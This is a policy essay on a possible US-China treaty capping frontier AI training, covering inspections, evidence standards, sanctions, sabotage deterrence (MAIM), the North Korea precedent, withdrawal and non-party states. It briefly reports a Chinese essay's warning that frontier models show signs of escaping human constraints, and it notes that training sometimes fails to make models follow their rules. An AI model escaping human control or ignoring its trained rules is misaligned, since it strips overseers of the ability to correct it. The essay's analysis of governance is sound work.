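In *AI Safety*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis before the September summit (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. He expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks at best, which is close to what the summit produced. Emily Otto was more hopeful about the problem of controlling AI, because she thought either country would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. Wagman's signs are meant to make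 both governments act before that point.

### Chinese positions

Chinese commentators mostly treated Amodei's September essay as a commercial and political move. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the state-run Global Times, accuses American companies of using safety to protect their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that testing and audit requirements would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders.

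As evidence, the newspaper points out that Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power while Amodei called for a slowdown. It also objects that Amodei wants to keep chips from China while asking China to accept limits. Asked about the essay, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for "open and inclusive development" of AI and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

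Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) think that Americans who support an AI slowdown and those who oppose one both want to contain China. If officials in Beijing share this view, a threat to slow China's AI development would confirm their suspicion, even if it came with a fair offer.

The charge is strongest against a slowdown that leaves export controls in place, because the leader would keep both its models and its advantage in chips. It is weaker against MIRI's ceiling, which would stop new frontier training in both countries and allow some access to chips. Chinese negotiators could still object to the American veto over sales of chipmaking equipment.

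Other Chinese writing takes the danger seriously. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

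Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, an opinion piece from the same month, argues that growing rivalry makes cooperation on AI safety, crisis communication and technical standards more important. Neither article commits the Chinese government to a ceiling. But the Qiushi essay is evidence that fear of losing control extends beyond American companies, and a deal would have to build on that fear.

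### From suspicion to a finding

If a satellite image and some missing chips suggested an undeclared data centre, MIRI's draft would let another party ask for an explanation within five days or request a challenge inspection. Five days is reasonable for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training ceiling in less time, so the parties would need to act without waiting for evidence of a prohibited run.

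The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar procedure. Any party can request a challenge inspection of another, and the convention's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host then has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although governments accused one another of violations. An accuser may fear exposing its sources, provoking a counter-request or finding nothing.

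Negotiators would also have to settle how much proof is needed to find a state in violation. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that it diverted nuclear material, if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, so that a government could not escape a finding by refusing access. But a government that is complying might also refuse access, to protect military secrets.

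The right standard depends on the response. Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile if:

probability of a violation > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + harm prevented)

If a response would prevent 100 units of harm, and wrongly suspending chip deliveries would cause 5, suspension is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds about 5 per cent. If a mistaken military strike would cause 300 units of harm, the threshold for a strike is 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a treaty should allow mild measures on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for force.

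By the same reasoning, a government that thought a violation could cause harm worth 10,000 would strike at a probability of only 3 per cent. The danger is that the more a leader fears superintelligence, the weaker the evidence that seems to justify an attack. A treaty therefore needs a standard of proof that one frightened government cannot lower.

A neutral technical body could report what inspectors found, but governments would decide what to do about it. MIRI's proposed council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could work well against a third country. If one of those two were suspected of a violation, the council could hardly settle the matter, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and its own power to respond.

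### Responses short of force

The measures in MIRI's draft range from extra monitoring to the use of force. Scher and colleagues note that detecting secret violations does not prevent open ones, so these measures have to work even against a government that no longer hides its violations.

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Clears up doubts or finds more evidence | Needs access |
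| Cutting off chips | Limits future growth | Leaves existing chips running |
| Surrender of hardware | Lengthens breakout time | Needs the violator's cooperation |
| Sanctions | Raise the cost of continuing | May take years |
| Restarting AI development | Removes much of the violator's advantage | Gives up the benefit of the limit |
| Sabotage or force | Can stop a site within days | May start a war |

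Cutting off a state's chip supply is the easiest of the stronger measures to carry out while only a few firms make the chips. But a state that already had enough chips could finish a training run long before they wore out, so a cut-off would be most useful at the first sign that a state is preparing to break the limits.

Gan's model of two AI powers relies on each threatening to restart development if the other cheats. The threat is credible only if the country that catches its rival cheating would rather race than wait. In the payoff table it would, since racing scores 1 and waiting scores 0.6. Gan also tries the higher risks of the simulated scenario, in which the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 per cent with a three-year pause and 80 per cent with an immediate race. At those risks, the leader would rather wait than race, even after catching its rival cheating. The threat becomes credible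 only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

This is a serious problem for MIRI's approach. Leaders who agreed with MIRI that racing is suicidal would have little reason to answer a violation by racing, and a violator would know it. Those leaders would need another way to remove the violator's gain, which helps explain why the draft allows force.

### Sabotage, force and the risk of escalation

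*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would use sabotage and force even without a treaty. On this view, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, a state would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, and would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or bomb the centres and their power supplies. Each side holds back because it expects the other to wreck any attempt to build it alone. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

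*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, from spying and covert sabotage to open attacks. It also suggests building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The main advantage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) over a treaty is that it requires no signature, only that a government be able to find and disable the other side's projects.

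The main limit on using force is that a government can easily hit a large declared site but cannot bomb one it has not found. Attacks may also push work into secrecy, as when Iraq began its secret uranium programme after Israel bombed its reactor. Sabotage may cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm probably wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

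The most serious objection to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the risk of escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, an event everyone can see. MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence, and nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably. The target might be a nuclear power that believed its project was lawful or harmless. It might retaliate against data centres, satellites or bases, and neither side would have much experience to help it judge where the other would stop.

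*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country developing powerful AI could make its rivals less tempted to start a preventive conflict. The country could commit to restraint and write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its models are trained to follow. But training sometimes fails to make models follow their rules, and rivals would need a way to check whether the models do. A treaty with inspections has the same aim but gives rivals better evidence, so they have less reason to bomb a project on suspicion.

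MIRI's last resort, force, is safer than MAIM in one respect, because the parties would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. A strike against a small non-party might also have the support of both superpowers. But a strike against either superpower would risk war about as much with the treaty as without it, so force is a weak guarantee in the case that matters most.

### North Korea's violation

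North Korea shows what can happen when inspectors detect a violation and governments cannot agree on an effective response. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, saying it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite images also pointed to two hidden waste sites.

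In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to those sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site at Yongbyon, but this could have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in the country, containing enough plutonium for several bombs.

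In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty again on 10 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It extracted plutonium from the rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council set up its sanctions regime five days later, about 14 years after inspectors had found the first discrepancies.

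Verification worked unusually well in North Korea's case, but the response failed because force was too dangerous, China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the main sanctions came after North Korea already had nuclear weapons. The freeze helped by stopping plutonium production for eight years. But governments had 14 years to find a response that worked, and an AI violator might leave them a few months. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the first responses before any violation, including who stops chip deliveries and on what evidence.

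### Withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty may keep everything it acquired as a member. North Korea kept its fuel rods, so it could move quickly once the inspectors had gone. A state leaving an AI agreement would keep its data centres and might have the right to use them without restriction. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 25 days, so the four months' notice that Finke recommends would help only if inspectors stayed and the chips remained restricted for those four months.

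American agreements on civilian nuclear trade generally give the United States the right to demand its materials and equipment back if a partner tests a bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. Chip sellers could require a similar right, or they could rent out computing from data centres outside the customer's country, so that there would be nothing to return. Neither measure would constrain the United States or China, which own most of the chips or can make their own. The main deterrent to either country leaving an agreement on AI limits is that the other would leave too.

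Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A clear rule on withdrawal can delay that decision but not prevent it.

### States that do not join

A pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning states that refuse.

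There are encouraging precedents for getting states to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties and later covered poorer countries' costs of giving them up. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Financial Action Task Force lists governments with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Both systems put pressure on governments that stay outside. But superintelligence might offer a non-party far more than refrigerants or loose banking rules did, so the same pressure might not be enough.

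While production of AI hardware stays concentrated, only a few governments have to agree. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have the main chip designers, factories, memory makers and lithography firms, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and machines. If these six cooperated, most other countries could not build a frontier data centre without their help. The six would still have to monitor countries that already had chips.

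That second group could grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose the country with the most chips has 10 million H100-equivalents, and the country ranked *k* has 10 million divided by *k*². Performing 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 chips, and 11 countries would have that many. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, 19 countries could do equivalent work after one year and 33 after two, even with no new chips. If every country's stock also grew 2.5 times a year, 30 countries could do it after one year and 83 after two. A state needs only about 80 chips to reach MIRI's ceiling in a year, so under that limit almost every country would need monitoring from the start.

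The spread of chip factories would be worse than the spread of chips, because each new supplier could undo a ban on sales to a state that had not joined. If each supplier's government independently had a 95 per cent chance of respecting the ban, it would hold 74 per cent of the time with six such governments, 54 per cent with 12 and 36 per cent with 20.
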